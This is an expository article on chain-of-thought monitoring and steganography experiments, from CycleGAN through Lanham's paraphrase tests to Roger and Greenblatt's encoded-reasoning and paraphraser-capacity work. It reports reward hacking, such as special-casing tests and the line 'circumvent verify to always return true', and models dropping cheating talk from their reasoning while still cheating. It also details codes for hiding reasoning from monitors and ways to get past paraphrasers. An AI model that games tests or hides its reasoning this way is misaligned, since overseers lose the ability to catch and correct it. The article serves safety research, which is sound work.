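# Encoded reasoning and steganography experiments as precursors of chain-of-thought obfuscation

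## How a chain of thought can hide what a model is doing

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes while working through a problem, before it gives its answer. AI developers read this text, usually with the help of a second model, because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it intends to. This works only while the text shows what the model is doing. Since 2023, researchers have run small experiments to test whether a model can hide information or reasoning in its CoT, a form of steganography (concealing a message inside text that looks innocent). In March 2025, OpenAI reported behavior close to what these researchers feared. A frontier reasoning model that was penalized for writing about cheating kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

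### How a model learns to reason in writing

At first, users got a CoT by telling a chat model to "think step by step". Reasoning models, which spread from late 2024, learn to write one during training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this process in detail.

The method is reinforcement learning: the model tries a problem many times, a program scores each try, and an update to the network makes the better tries more likely. For each question DeepSeek-AI's first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 outputs, each a CoT followed by an answer. A rule scored the answer, by comparing it with the known solution in mathematics and by running it against predefined tests in programming. The company also rewarded outputs that kept the reasoning inside designated tags, but it left the content of the reasoning unscored. The reward r of each output then gave its advantage A within the group of 16:

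A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 programs pass their tests and score 1, and the other twelve score 0, ignoring the reward for tags. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing output has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. The update raises the probability of everything in the passing outputs, both CoT and code, and lowers the probability of the failing outputs. Training this way raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its CoTs also grew longer, although nobody had asked for longer ones.

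Training that rewards only the final answer puts little pressure on a model to make its chain of thought (CoT) look acceptable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares the CoT to the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, because training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. The CoT may therefore contain things that training punishes in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

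### Reward hacking, and why developers read the reasoning

The scoring rule records only whether a program passed its tests, not how it passed them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) calls passing tests a proxy for working code, and a model can pass the tests without writing code that works. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward in a way the developer did not intend.

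Suppose a developer asks for a function that counts the working days between two dates and supplies ten tests. The model opens the test file, copies the ten expected answers and submits a function that looks them up. All ten tests pass, but the function is useless for any other pair of dates. This *special-casing* of tests is common enough that *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes it in a taxonomy of reward hacks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) also found it in *SpecBench*, where they gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests and withheld a second set of tests. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line hash table of memorised test inputs. On the longest tasks, the gap between the two pass rates was as large as 100 percentage points, which means passing every visible test and failing every withheld one.

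Not all of that gap is cheating, because an agent that builds each feature honestly but fails to make the features work together also does well on the visible tests and badly on the rest. Reading the CoT sometimes reveals whether an agent cheated or just programmed poorly, which can't be determined from scores alone. For example, Rogero quotes a line that one of OpenAI's models wrote during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true."

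A CoT monitor is a program or second model that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that typically one frontier model reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another. A model's *monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from its CoT.

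Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the text to be informative, necessity and propensity. Necessity comes from the transformer, the architecture of nearly all frontier models. Each time a transformer produces a token (a word or piece of a word), information passes through a fixed number of layers, and results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through tokens already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the CoT, which serves as working memory. Propensity means that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. Copying ten answers into a table takes hardly any working memory, so a monitor that catches it is probably relying on propensity. Training should be able to remove that tendency more easily than the need to write out long reasoning.

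The evidence that reading the CoT helps monitors is good but uneven. In almost every setting that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers, monitors that could read the CoT did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. In a smaller check described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote a classifier that OpenAI ran over 2,752 past queries to its o3 model. METR read the 15 highest-scoring cases and found that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. But o3 had described much the same reasoning in its visible output, so the check showed that the CoT was readable but revealed little about what it adds. However, the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, reported a British simulation in which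 an OpenAI model checking another's logs missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full CoT. OpenAI has not explained why the model did worse with the CoT.

### From reading the reasoning to penalising it

A developer with a working monitor will be tempted to include its output in the training reward. Training that rewards or penalises the reasoning steps as well as the final result is called process supervision, and mild forms of it are already in use. For the released version of R1, DeepSeek-AI rewarded chains of thought that stayed in one language, and its safety reward model scored the reasoning along with the answer.

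Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, write the combined reward as

r = r_task − p_CoT

where r_task is the reward for a correct result and p_CoT the penalty for forbidden content in the CoT. Put the penalty at 0.4 in the working-days example. A model that special-cases the tests and writes about it earns 0.6. If it special-cases them without a word that the monitor recognises, it earns 1. An honest function that works earns 1 too, but on a hard task the model may seldom find one, and an honest failure earns nothing. The silent cheat is the easiest way to full marks.

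Training can also put pressure on the CoT unintentionally. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewards or penalties on the final output alone may change how the model writes its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues list this effect, called *feedback spillover*, among the ways monitorability could decline.

METR warned that penalties of this sort might in the worst case teach a model to "subtly encode or omit all its misaligned reasoning". Encoding differs from omission in that the reasoning is still present in the chain of thought, but in a disguised form.

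### Plain, vacuous, internalised and encoded reasoning

Skaf and colleagues supply most of the vocabulary, and the working-days function can illustrate it.

When the model reasons in plain English, it writes that the test file contains the ten answers and that it will return them. Its code then does what the reasoning describes, and any monitor that reads English can flag that reasoning.

A vacuous chain of thought (CoT) doesn't affect the model's output. For example, the model writes a paragraph praising clean code and then produces a lookup table, which it would also have produced after an empty CoT.

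Internalised reasoning happens in the activations. The model writes at length about leap years while using the computation at each token to work out how to use the stored answers. It needs only the computation that comes with writing the text, so a passage of the same length on another subject would also work.

Reasoning is *load-bearing* when changing its wording changes the answer. Plain reasoning is often load-bearing. Encoded reasoning, which Skaf and colleagues call steganographic, is also load-bearing, but the text contains the needed information in a form the monitor cannot read. For example, a model might learn to write "a careful approach" when it is about to use the stored answers and "a thorough approach" when it is about to compute. Both phrases would look harmless to the monitor, but swapping them would change the program the model writes. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding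 Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) had defined encoded reasoning similarly two years earlier, as steganography that hides relevant intermediate steps in the generated text.

Unlike the terms above, which describe how a model uses its text, *obfuscated* is defined relative to a particular monitor. Reasoning is obfuscated if that monitor does not detect what it is meant to detect, although the behaviour persists. For example, a filter that searches for "test file" and "hack" will pass a CoT about "the answers in the checking script", which a human reader would catch at once. A patient enough reader might even notice that "careful" keeps appearing before lookup tables. An experiment with a crude word filter can therefore produce reasoning that is obfuscated by definition but clear to anybody else.

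### Omitted thoughts and coded thoughts

A chain of thought may omit a thought because the model did the work in its activations or because it hardly needed to think. It may also include the thought in a code that only a reader with the key can understand. These cases fit two aspects of monitorability that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates, since omission is a failure of coverage and a code is a failure of legibility.

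Models often omit from their chain of thought something that influenced their answer, without using any code. In the study behind Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers slipped models a hint about the answer to a test question. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Exame.

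Encoded reasoning and unwritten reasoning also have different remedies. For encoded reasoning, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a model to translate it into text that a monitor can use. A translator can't recover reasoning that was never written down, so for that problem the paper proposes measuring which dangerous things a model can do without its CoT. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks a proxy for each problem: capability without a CoT, and *CoT controllability*, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its CoT when told to. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

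Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, tell the cases apart by tampering with the CoT and watching the probability of the model's original answer. They delete the CoT, replace it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length, or have another model reword it. The rewording is a *paraphrase test*, and a fall suggests that the exact wording carried information. The definitions lead one to expect the following:

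| Reasoning | CoT deleted | CoT replaced by irrelevant text | CoT reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and load-bearing | falls | falls | little change |
| Vacuous | little change | little change | little change |
| Internalised | falls | little change | little change |
| Encoded | falls | falls | falls |

For the paraphrase test, let p be the probability of the answer after the original CoT and p′ its probability after the reworded one. The score is

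(log p′ − log p) / −(log p′ + log p)

which is 0 if rewording makes no difference and approaches −1 as p′ goes to zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 gives −0.91. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.95, which few people would call alarming, already gives −0.67. The raw number is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is using a code, and Liu and colleagues sensibly compare each model with its own scores before the training that was meant to spoil it.

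### What would make an experiment a precursor

Several groups had shown or predicted some kind of hidden reasoning before OpenAI's report. Loose resemblances to what happened in frontier training are easy to find in hindsight, so an early experiment counts as a precursor here only if it meets four criteria.

1. It came first. Skaf and colleagues present their work as an extension of OpenAI's finding, so it may help to explain the finding but cannot have predicted it.
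2. It had the same cause, a reward for the outcome together with a penalty on the visible reasoning. If researchers simply ask a model to hide something, they learn about its abilities and not about what this kind of training does.
3. It had the same effect: the behaviour stays and talk of it goes. If the model stops cheating when it can no longer write about cheating, or loses the ability to do the task, the penalty has done something else.
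4. The model found the concealment itself. Liu and colleagues taught theirs, by fine-tuning a model on 5,000 examples per task in which a fixed codebook had already disguised the reasoning. That proves a model can run a code. Whether it would ever stumble on one is a separate matter, and Roger and Greenblatt thought it might be very hard, since encoded reasoning so rarely appears in the text that models learn from.

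None of the four marks requires a code. Skaf and colleagues note that earlier work had shown obfuscation under process supervision but had not shown that the cleaned-up CoTs carried hidden information. OpenAI's model may have left out the incriminating thoughts. If so, an experiment on omission could be a closer precursor than one that uses a cipher.

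## Early predictions and the first test, 2017 to mid-2023

### An image model that hid photographs in maps

An image model called CycleGAN gave an early example of a neural network hiding information without anyone asking it to. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. When it turned a photograph into a map and then back into a photograph, the result contained details that nobody could see on the map. For example, a pattern of black dots on a building's white roof reappeared in the right places, even though the map showed that area as solid grey.

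The explanation lies in how CycleGAN learns. It has two halves: F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). Training pushes both to produce pictures that could pass for real ones, with further networks acting as judges. It also pushes each round trip to end where it began, by minimising

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

which adds up the differences between the original pictures and the rebuilt ones.

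These two goals conflict. Photographs with different roof colours and different trees can all correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to rebuild a particular photograph. If F drew the dots visibly on the map, the result would no longer look like a map. F can meet both goals by storing the dots in variations of shade too faint to notice. Training produced this solution without anyone designing it, because every small change that made the photograph easier to recover without spoiling the map lowered the total. G changed too, and as training went on, Chu and colleagues could make it produce a photograph of their choosing with smaller and smaller alterations to a map.

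They tested for the hidden signal by slightly altering the map. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a person to see, damaged the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise did little harm, so most of the information was in the map's finest detail rather than in its roads and blocks.

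CycleGAN meets several of the criteria for a precursor, even though it is an image model. It came early, nobody taught it the code, and its training combined a reward for the outcome with pressure on how the intermediate product looked. But it had no misbehaviour to conceal, and its training method made codes easy to find. For each pixel of the map, training could calculate which slight change in shade would help G. A language model has to choose between whole words, such as "careful" and "thorough", and usually gets one score at the end, so training can only discover by trial whether the choice mattered.

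### Why a language model might do the same

In August 2022, Ray's *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* described how a language model could develop a code. Language offers many ways of saying the same thing, which Ray calls the null space of natural language. "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack" mean much the same, so the choice between them can carry other information. Choices of punctuation and word order can do this too.

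Ray then imagines a common training loop in which the model writes many chains of thought, someone scores them, and the successful ones go back into the training set. At first the model chooses randomly between equivalent phrases, but some choices happen to coincide with information that helps with the answer. Those choices appear more often in the successful chains of thought, so the next round of training strengthens them. Ray stresses that this requires no intention to deceive and no understanding of what a reader would notice.

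Developers often restrain such training with a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Ray expected the penalty to push a code into the null space, where it would incur no penalty. A commenter pointed out that this was wrong because shifting probability between synonyms also increases KL divergence. Ray accepted the point and made a weaker claim, that hiding information incurs the smallest penalty where the original model already spread its probability across several words.

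The penalty for diverging from the original model discourages odd wording far more than it discourages a code built from ordinary wording, which is the kind a reader would be least likely to spot. If the original model gives each of two phrases a probability of 0.5, always writing the one the code requires adds log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of divergence. Forcing a phrase that had a probability of 0.01 adds log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits.

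Another commenter, Vaniver, raised what seems to me the harder problem for the prediction.

One objection to the prediction is that a model that has worked out a useful fact could just write it down, since a plain statement serves the later steps equally well and needs no code. Ray answered that a code helps when the plain statement would be improbable under the original model, for example because the concept has no name yet. Few steps in an ordinary problem are like that, so the prediction requires some reason why writing a thought down plainly would lower the model's reward.

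*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (Roger, 2023) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could lead a model to encode reasoning in its answers, an argument borrowed from a comment by the essayist Gwern Branwen. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the well-rated kind more likely. Gwern assumes that raters like answers to be both correct and short. Hard questions need intermediate steps, and a short answer has no room for them. A model could satisfy both preferences by encoding its intermediate results in the wording of a short answer.

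Gwern's example is the question "42 × 42?". Suppose a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers, and that, by accident, the word "a" in its opening sentence makes the lower answer more likely while "an" makes the higher one more likely. If the model writes "a", gives the lower answer and is correct, training strengthens both the choice of "a" and its link to the lower answer. If the same thing happens over many questions, and then with commas as well, these accidental links could develop into a code.

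Length has turned out to be a weaker motive for encoding reasoning than this assumes, at least for reasoning models such as R1-Zero, whose reward did not penalise length. Disapproval of the reasoning itself is a more serious motive. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, suggested that RLHF might push a model to disguise reasoning that the reward model would mark down. Roger and Greenblatt similarly argued that raters may penalise a step the user didn't expect, even though it leads to an answer they reward. OpenAI later used the same combination of penalised reasoning and rewarded answers.

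### The difficulty of finding a code

Roger argued that a model trained only on human text won't hide crucial information in what it writes, because it writes what people would have written. Reinforcement learning removes that protection, since the model then learns from its own output. Roger and Greenblatt compare this to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned to play better than the humans in its training data. Roger also worried that encoding could spread between models, because a model trained on another's encoded text would predict that text better by learning the code.

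The comparison with AlphaGo overstates how easily a model could learn a code, though. A Go program can improve in small steps because a slightly better move wins slightly more games. A code helps a model only if it chooses between words such as "careful" and "thorough" according to what it has worked out, and its later steps respond to that choice. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already happens to do, so both habits must appear together before they can be rewarded. Roger and Greenblatt therefore made their prediction conditional on models being able to "explore their way into it".

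Gwern's example partly answers this. A large network contains many accidental links between words and answers, so it may already have a weak ability to read a one-bit code. A code that can carry a whole argument is much harder to develop. Roger doubted that reinforcement learning would build an entirely new language, because the model would have to rebuild the circuits it uses to read, write and reason. He said he might be underestimating what reinforcement learning could do with enough computing power.

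He expected models to hide information in their English by default once RLHF had given them a reason to, but he also thought they would probably keep reasoning in English. The second prediction is part of the three hypotheses that his post's title refers to: the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will be built around language models, such models can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single pass through the network, and they will solve complex tasks by writing English. He gave the three together a probability of about 20%, assuming that such systems arrive before 2030.

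These arguments were made without data. A literature survey by the LessWrong user artkpv, in *artkpv's Shortform*, lists only discussions for 2022 and no experiments. Ray had sketched an experiment that would show a model some helpful information at the first step of a task, remove it, and measure whether the model still did better at later steps than a model that never saw it. One commenter proposed a remedy in which a second language model would rewrite the reasoning so that only its meaning got through. Ray replied that remedies were premature and that researchers should first demonstrate the problem.

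### The first paraphrase test

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, looked for encoded reasoning by rewriting a model's chains of thought. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained with RLHF. They told it to think step by step through eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of four sentences.

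A language model then reworded the beginning of each chain of thought (the first sentence, then the first two, and so on), with instructions to convey exactly the same information. It didn't see the question, so it had no reason to add anything that would help with the answer. The original model finished the reasoning from the reworded text and answered. Lanham and colleagues didn't reword the whole chain of thought before asking for an answer, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and a faithful paraphrase would repeat it.

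The logic is the same as adding noise to CycleGAN's maps. If the model depends on a code in the phrasing, accuracy should fall towards the level it reaches with no chain of thought at all. The room for such a fall varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | +15.32 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | +4.38 |
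| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 | +3.77 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | +2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | +2.28 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42 | 43 | +1.02 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | +0.77 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |

Rewording the chain of thought left accuracy close to the original on almost all tasks, no matter how much of the text the paraphraser changed. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the phrasing of the chain of thought was unlikely to explain its benefit to the model.

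They also checked how often the model gave the same answer as before. With ordinary reasoning, that proportion should rise as the paraphrased part gets longer, because the model has more of its original argument to work from. If the reasoning contained a code, a partial paraphrase would corrupt the message up to that point and the model would have to work it out again, so the proportion would stay flat or fall. It rose smoothly for most tasks. The rise was slightly flatter for AQuA and LogiQA in the early steps of six-sentence chains of thought, but the accuracy results made it unlikely that a code was helping the model on those tasks.

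Most of the useful evidence from the eight tasks comes from AQuA, the only one where the model both relied heavily on its reasoning and gained a lot from it. On ARC Easy, the chain of thought added less than one point, so there was almost no gain for rewording to remove. In a separate test, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and asked for an answer at once. This changed the answer less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

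Even so, the result was evidence against the bolder predictions. The model had been through RLHF, which Roger had predicted in March would produce codes by default, but it showed no sign of depending on one. In October, Roger and Greenblatt wrote that current models were unlikely to be using encoded reasoning on such problems.

### What rewording could not detect

A paraphraser instructed to preserve information will also preserve a code contained in that information. A model could signal something through its choice of example or the order of its points, and both can survive rewording. One of Ray's commenters had predicted that hidden information would appear more readily in the content of the text than in odd grammar, because the KL penalty would discourage unusual grammar more strongly. The model also continued its reasoning in its own words after each paraphrase, so it could have rebuilt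 whatever the paraphraser had destroyed.

The experiment didn't closely match the situations that worried Gwern and Roger either. Gwern described a model that hides its working because it has no room to show it, but this model was told to think step by step. It also had little to conceal, because an algebra problem contains no step that a rater would disapprove of, and Lanham and colleagues didn't penalize the reasoning. Their result provides little evidence about what a model would do under such a penalty, or whether it could use a code if someone taught it one.

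Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent view of how the model reached its answers, so they could test particular explanations but couldn't know whether they had thought of all of them. Replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which counted against the idea that the model was merely using the extra computing time.

Rewording a chain of thought also can't reveal reasoning that the model never wrote down. In the same paper, Lanham and colleagues compared how often a chain of thought changed the answers of models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, it did so less often for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 13-billion-parameter one. On simple addition, models were more likely to give the same answer with and without written reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. The larger models had less need to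 write their reasoning down, so they could leave more of it out without having to encode it.

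## Teaching a model to encode a reasoning step, October 2023

Lanham and colleagues had looked for encoded reasoning in a model that wasn't trained to produce it, and had found no sign of it. In October 2023, Roger and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took on the easier task of inventing a code and training a model to use it. They saw little alternative, because if models of the time weren't encoding reasoning on the problems where a CoT helped most, nobody could study it there. In the same paper, they measured how much hidden information a text can still carry after a second model has reworded it.

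### A flattering answer that takes working out

The task tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe. The model reads a short biography and then a political question with a liberal and a conservative answer. A sycophantic model picks whichever answer matches the user's politics. The biographies in the original dataset made those politics obvious, so Roger and Greenblatt replaced each one with a small puzzle in which the user gives a birth year and says whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age.

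If the user was born in 1950 and disliked the president who won when they were 22, the model has to add 22 to 1950, recall that a Republican won in 1972, reverse the party because the user disliked him, and conclude that the user is liberal before it can pick the flattering answer. The elections ran from 1952 to 2020 and the birth years started at 1945, so some users would have been toddlers when the president they disliked took office.

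GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, did badly at this task when it had to answer immediately. A plain CoT would fix that, but it would say something like "the user is a liberal and will want the liberal answer", which any monitor checking for sycophancy would flag.

Roger and Greenblatt hid one reasoning step, the election year, by assigning a different opening sentence to each of the 18 elections in the range. An answer that starts with "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" means 1972, and one that starts with "To build my understanding, I will reflect on the hypothetical results" means 2008. All 18 sentences sound like filler, and a reader without the list would learn nothing from them.

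The opening encodes only the year, so the model still has to recall who won and whether the user approved. Two openings, one for each party, could have encoded everything the final answer needs, but the model would then have had to get from a birth year to a party before writing its first word. With 18 openings, it only has to add two numbers before it starts writing, and it can recall the history after the opening has encoded the year.

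That is why writing the year down helps, and a coded note serves as working memory just as well as a plain one. Without a code, a model can hide only as many dependent steps as it has layers. Roger and Greenblatt warn that with a good code, a model could hide as many steps as its number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens it writes. For a model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens, the limit would rise from 100 steps to 100,000.

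### What the model learned

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, training it further on examples of the output they wanted. One version learned to answer straight away and another to answer after a plain CoT. A third learned to begin with the opening that matched the election. The fourth, a control, learned to begin with one of the 18 openings at random. They trained each version on 2,000 demonstrations for three *epochs*, or passes through the data.

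Each training example demonstrating the code consisted of the biography and question, then the correct opening, then the answer the user would like. At test time, the model saw only the biography and question from each of 1,000 new examples and had to write the opening itself. One reader of Roger and Greenblatt's announcement thought a program wrote the opening for the model, which would have made the result much less interesting. The reply was that the program did so only in the training examples.

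The model with the code agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% for the model that answered immediately. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%.

The random openings did no better than answering immediately. An opening sentence gives the model a dozen more tokens of computation before it answers, which alone might have helped, but in this control it didn't. The gain came from the match between the sentence's wording and the year.

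The 80% is an average over six training runs, in two of which the model never learned to use the code accurately. If those two runs only matched the 54% accuracy of the direct answers, the other four must have averaged about 93%. The advantage over the controls was statistically significant even with the two failed runs included (p < 0.03).

The experiment shows that even a model as modest as GPT-3.5-Turbo can carry out a step of reasoning, write the result in a form no outsider would recognise, and read it back a sentence later. Nobody had shown this before for a language model's own reasoning. But the experimenters supplied the code by choosing the 18 sentences and assigning them to years, and they wrote 2,000 worked examples. The examples showed the model both how to choose the sentence according to the year and how to choose the answer according to the sentence, so it never had to discover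 both at once by chance. A third of the runs failed despite this help.

The experiment also had no reward for the outcome and no penalty on the reasoning. The demonstrations taught the model to be sycophantic, so it was not keeping up a bad behavior that training was meant to remove. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a model can do after training on demonstrations, and it has few features of a precursor besides its early date.

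Roger and Greenblatt stated this clearly and asked others to study when reinforcement learning would lead to encoded reasoning. Their own quick attempts, described that December in *Some negative steganography results*, failed to produce even a one-bit code.

Later evidence gives more support to teaching by demonstration. *StegoBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether fine-tuning can teach models 18 methods of hiding messages in text, drawn from the wider literature. The training works when the code depends on local choices between tokens, such as which of two synonyms to write. In the best cases, the models got between 0.2% and 3.2% of the hidden bits wrong. Codes that depend on the structure of a whole passage were far less reliable, and larger models often did no better than small ones. The election code is one of the easier ones, because the first few words are enough to identify which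 of its 18 openings is being used.

### Measuring what a text can hide

If a model learned a code, a developer could try to break it by having a second model reword everything the first one writes. Roger and Greenblatt proposed running this rewording, which Lanham and colleagues had used as a test, as a defence while the model is working. They wanted to know how much hidden information would get past it.

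No models had codes of their own, so the researchers couldn't measure directly how much a model could hide. Instead, they wrote the strongest codes they could, as programs that could call language models any number of times, and measured how well those codes worked. They argue that if a model can't invent a better code than a person with a computer can, then the performance of the human-written codes is an upper limit on what a model could hide.

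Each trial has four steps.

1. Encode. A writer model answers a question while hiding a random string of n bits in the answer.
2. Paraphrase. A weaker model rewords the answer.
3. Decode. A program or model that knows the code tries to recover the string from the reworded text.
4. Score. A judge compares the answer with a reference answer, both before and after the rewording.

The scoring penalizes both the code and the paraphraser for making the answers worse. Training rewards good answers, so a code that ruins them would not survive, and a paraphraser that ruins them is useless. Without the scoring, a paraphraser could succeed by returning no text, since that would remove every hidden bit.

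Two of the codes came from *watermarking*, a technique for marking text as machine-made by nudging a model's word probabilities in a pattern that a program can detect later. These needed access to the probabilities, so a small open model, Llama 2, did the writing. The other four worked by instruction, with GPT-4 as the writer in most of the experiments:

| Code | What the writer does | Length of message |
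|---|---|---|
| Openings | Starts with one of 16 fixed sentences | 4 bits |
| Age | Starts by claiming to be a chatbot of a certain age, from 0 to 63 | 6 bits |
| Acronyms | Works a string of six characters into the answer | 30 bits |
| Scratchpad | Devises a code for the question at hand, then uses it | 30 bits |

The measure of success is *capacity*, the average number of bits that get through per answer. Roger and Greenblatt count how often the decoder recovers the whole string exactly, call that fraction f, and assume that the rest of the time the decoder is left with a random wrong string. The capacity is then

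C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

Here n is the length of the string, and the two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that remains after decoding. For the code with 16 openings, n = 4.

- With f = 1/16 the decoder is right as often as a blind guess would be. The formula gives 4 − 0.25 − 3.75 = 0 bits.
- With f = 1/2 it gives 4 − 0.5 − 2.45, or about 1.05 bits.
- With f = 1 nothing is left to subtract, and all 4 bits get through.

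In the middle case, the capacity is less than 2 bits even though half of the four-bit messages arrive intact. The recipient can't tell which messages are scrambled, so it has to discount them all.

The formula gives no credit for a nearly correct message, so it tends to underestimate capacity. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimation methods and reached the same conclusions.

### What rewording removed

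The paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo, given one of two instructions. The plain version asked it to reword the answer and keep all the information. The *context-aware* version also included the question and asked it to keep only what was relevant to that question. The difference is clearest with the age code, because the context-aware paraphraser can drop a chatbot's claim to be 37 from an answer about algebra, while the plain one will keep the claim as information.

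Before rewording, some of the codes hid several bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Afterwards, the capacity almost always fell below 2 bits per answer. Answers to one of the algebra questions ran to about 750 bytes (a byte is roughly one character), which gives the headline figure of at most about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Llama 2's answers to those questions had an average entropy of about 521 bits, a measure of how much freedom the model had in choosing its words, so rewording prevented nearly all of that freedom from being used to hide information.

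On the algebra questions, only acronyms and scratchpads carried a noticeable amount of information past the context-aware paraphraser. The code with 16 openings, the most similar to the one GPT-3.5-Turbo had learned, carried almost none. This is encouraging because it suggests that the election code would also have failed if someone had reworded the opening before the model answered.

The acronyms survived paraphrasing because the model used them as text that the paraphraser left unchanged, such as names and passwords. When asked to write a story, the model set it in "a small town called NNOLMH", where the six letters were the hidden message. The paraphraser rewrote the story but kept the name. When asked for a password of at least ten characters, the model offered 6JUSHQ, which is too short but spells out the message, and the paraphraser kept that as well.

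Strings like these look odd, so Roger and Greenblatt added another check in which GPT-3.5-Turbo scored each answer for suspiciousness. The check caught blatant acronyms. They then adapted the code to test its own answers for suspiciousness first and replace any suspicious ones with innocent answers. The adapted code avoided the penalty and still conveyed an average of 2 bits, with a small loss in quality.

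The average of 2 bits can be misleading. The acronym messages are 30 bits long, and by the formula a capacity of 2 bits corresponds to f of about 0.08, so roughly one answer in twelve delivers its complete message and the rest deliver nothing. Such a channel is close to useless for reasoning, because each step depends on the one before it. It might be enough for two copies of a model that need to agree on something once. Roger and Greenblatt say in their announcement that their method doesn't address that danger, since even a single bit could suffice.

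They also explain why this kind of code is hard to eliminate when the paraphraser is about as capable as the decoder. A hidden message gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser doesn't. If each independently detects a message with probability q, the capacity for an n-bit message is about nq(1 − q). With n = 30 and q = 0.9, that is 2.7 bits per answer, even though the paraphraser catches nine messages in ten.

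### What rewording cost

The loss in quality depended on the kind of text. Roger and Greenblatt used AQUA-RAT, the algebra word problems on which Lanham and colleagues had found the largest benefit from a CoT. They also used AlpacaEval, a varied set of requests, some of them open-ended. GPT-4 judged how often the answers beat the reference.

On the algebra problems, GPT-4 wrote much better solutions than GPT-3.5-Turbo, and its solutions kept almost all of that advantage when GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded them with the question in view. Two comparisons tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo was ignoring the text and solving the problems itself. In one, it wrote new solutions with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. In the other, it wrote its own solutions and then pasted GPT-4's answer on the end. Rewording beat both, so the paraphraser was passing on GPT-4's ideas without its phrasing, as the defence requires.

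On AlpacaEval the same treatment cut performance by 8%, even when the answers had no hidden message in them.

The judge in the algebra experiment considered only how good the working appeared and ignored whether the final answer was correct, on the grounds that a paraphraser can easily copy a final answer. So the experiment doesn't show whether a model would still reach the right answer if it had to continue from a paraphrase of the first half of its working, which is how the defence would operate inside a CoT.

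The defence, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded everything GPT-4 wrote, added just 5% to the bill at October 2023 prices. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

### How few bits are few enough

Whether 3 bits per kilobyte is safe depends on what the bits are for. Roger and Greenblatt thought the rate was low enough to make encoded reasoning mostly useless. In the announcement, they gave the example of a code that can hide at most 2 bits per kilobyte. A model that can read at most 100 kilobytes at once could then read at most 200 hidden bits at a time, which is too few for a detailed plan to exploit a flaw in an operating system.

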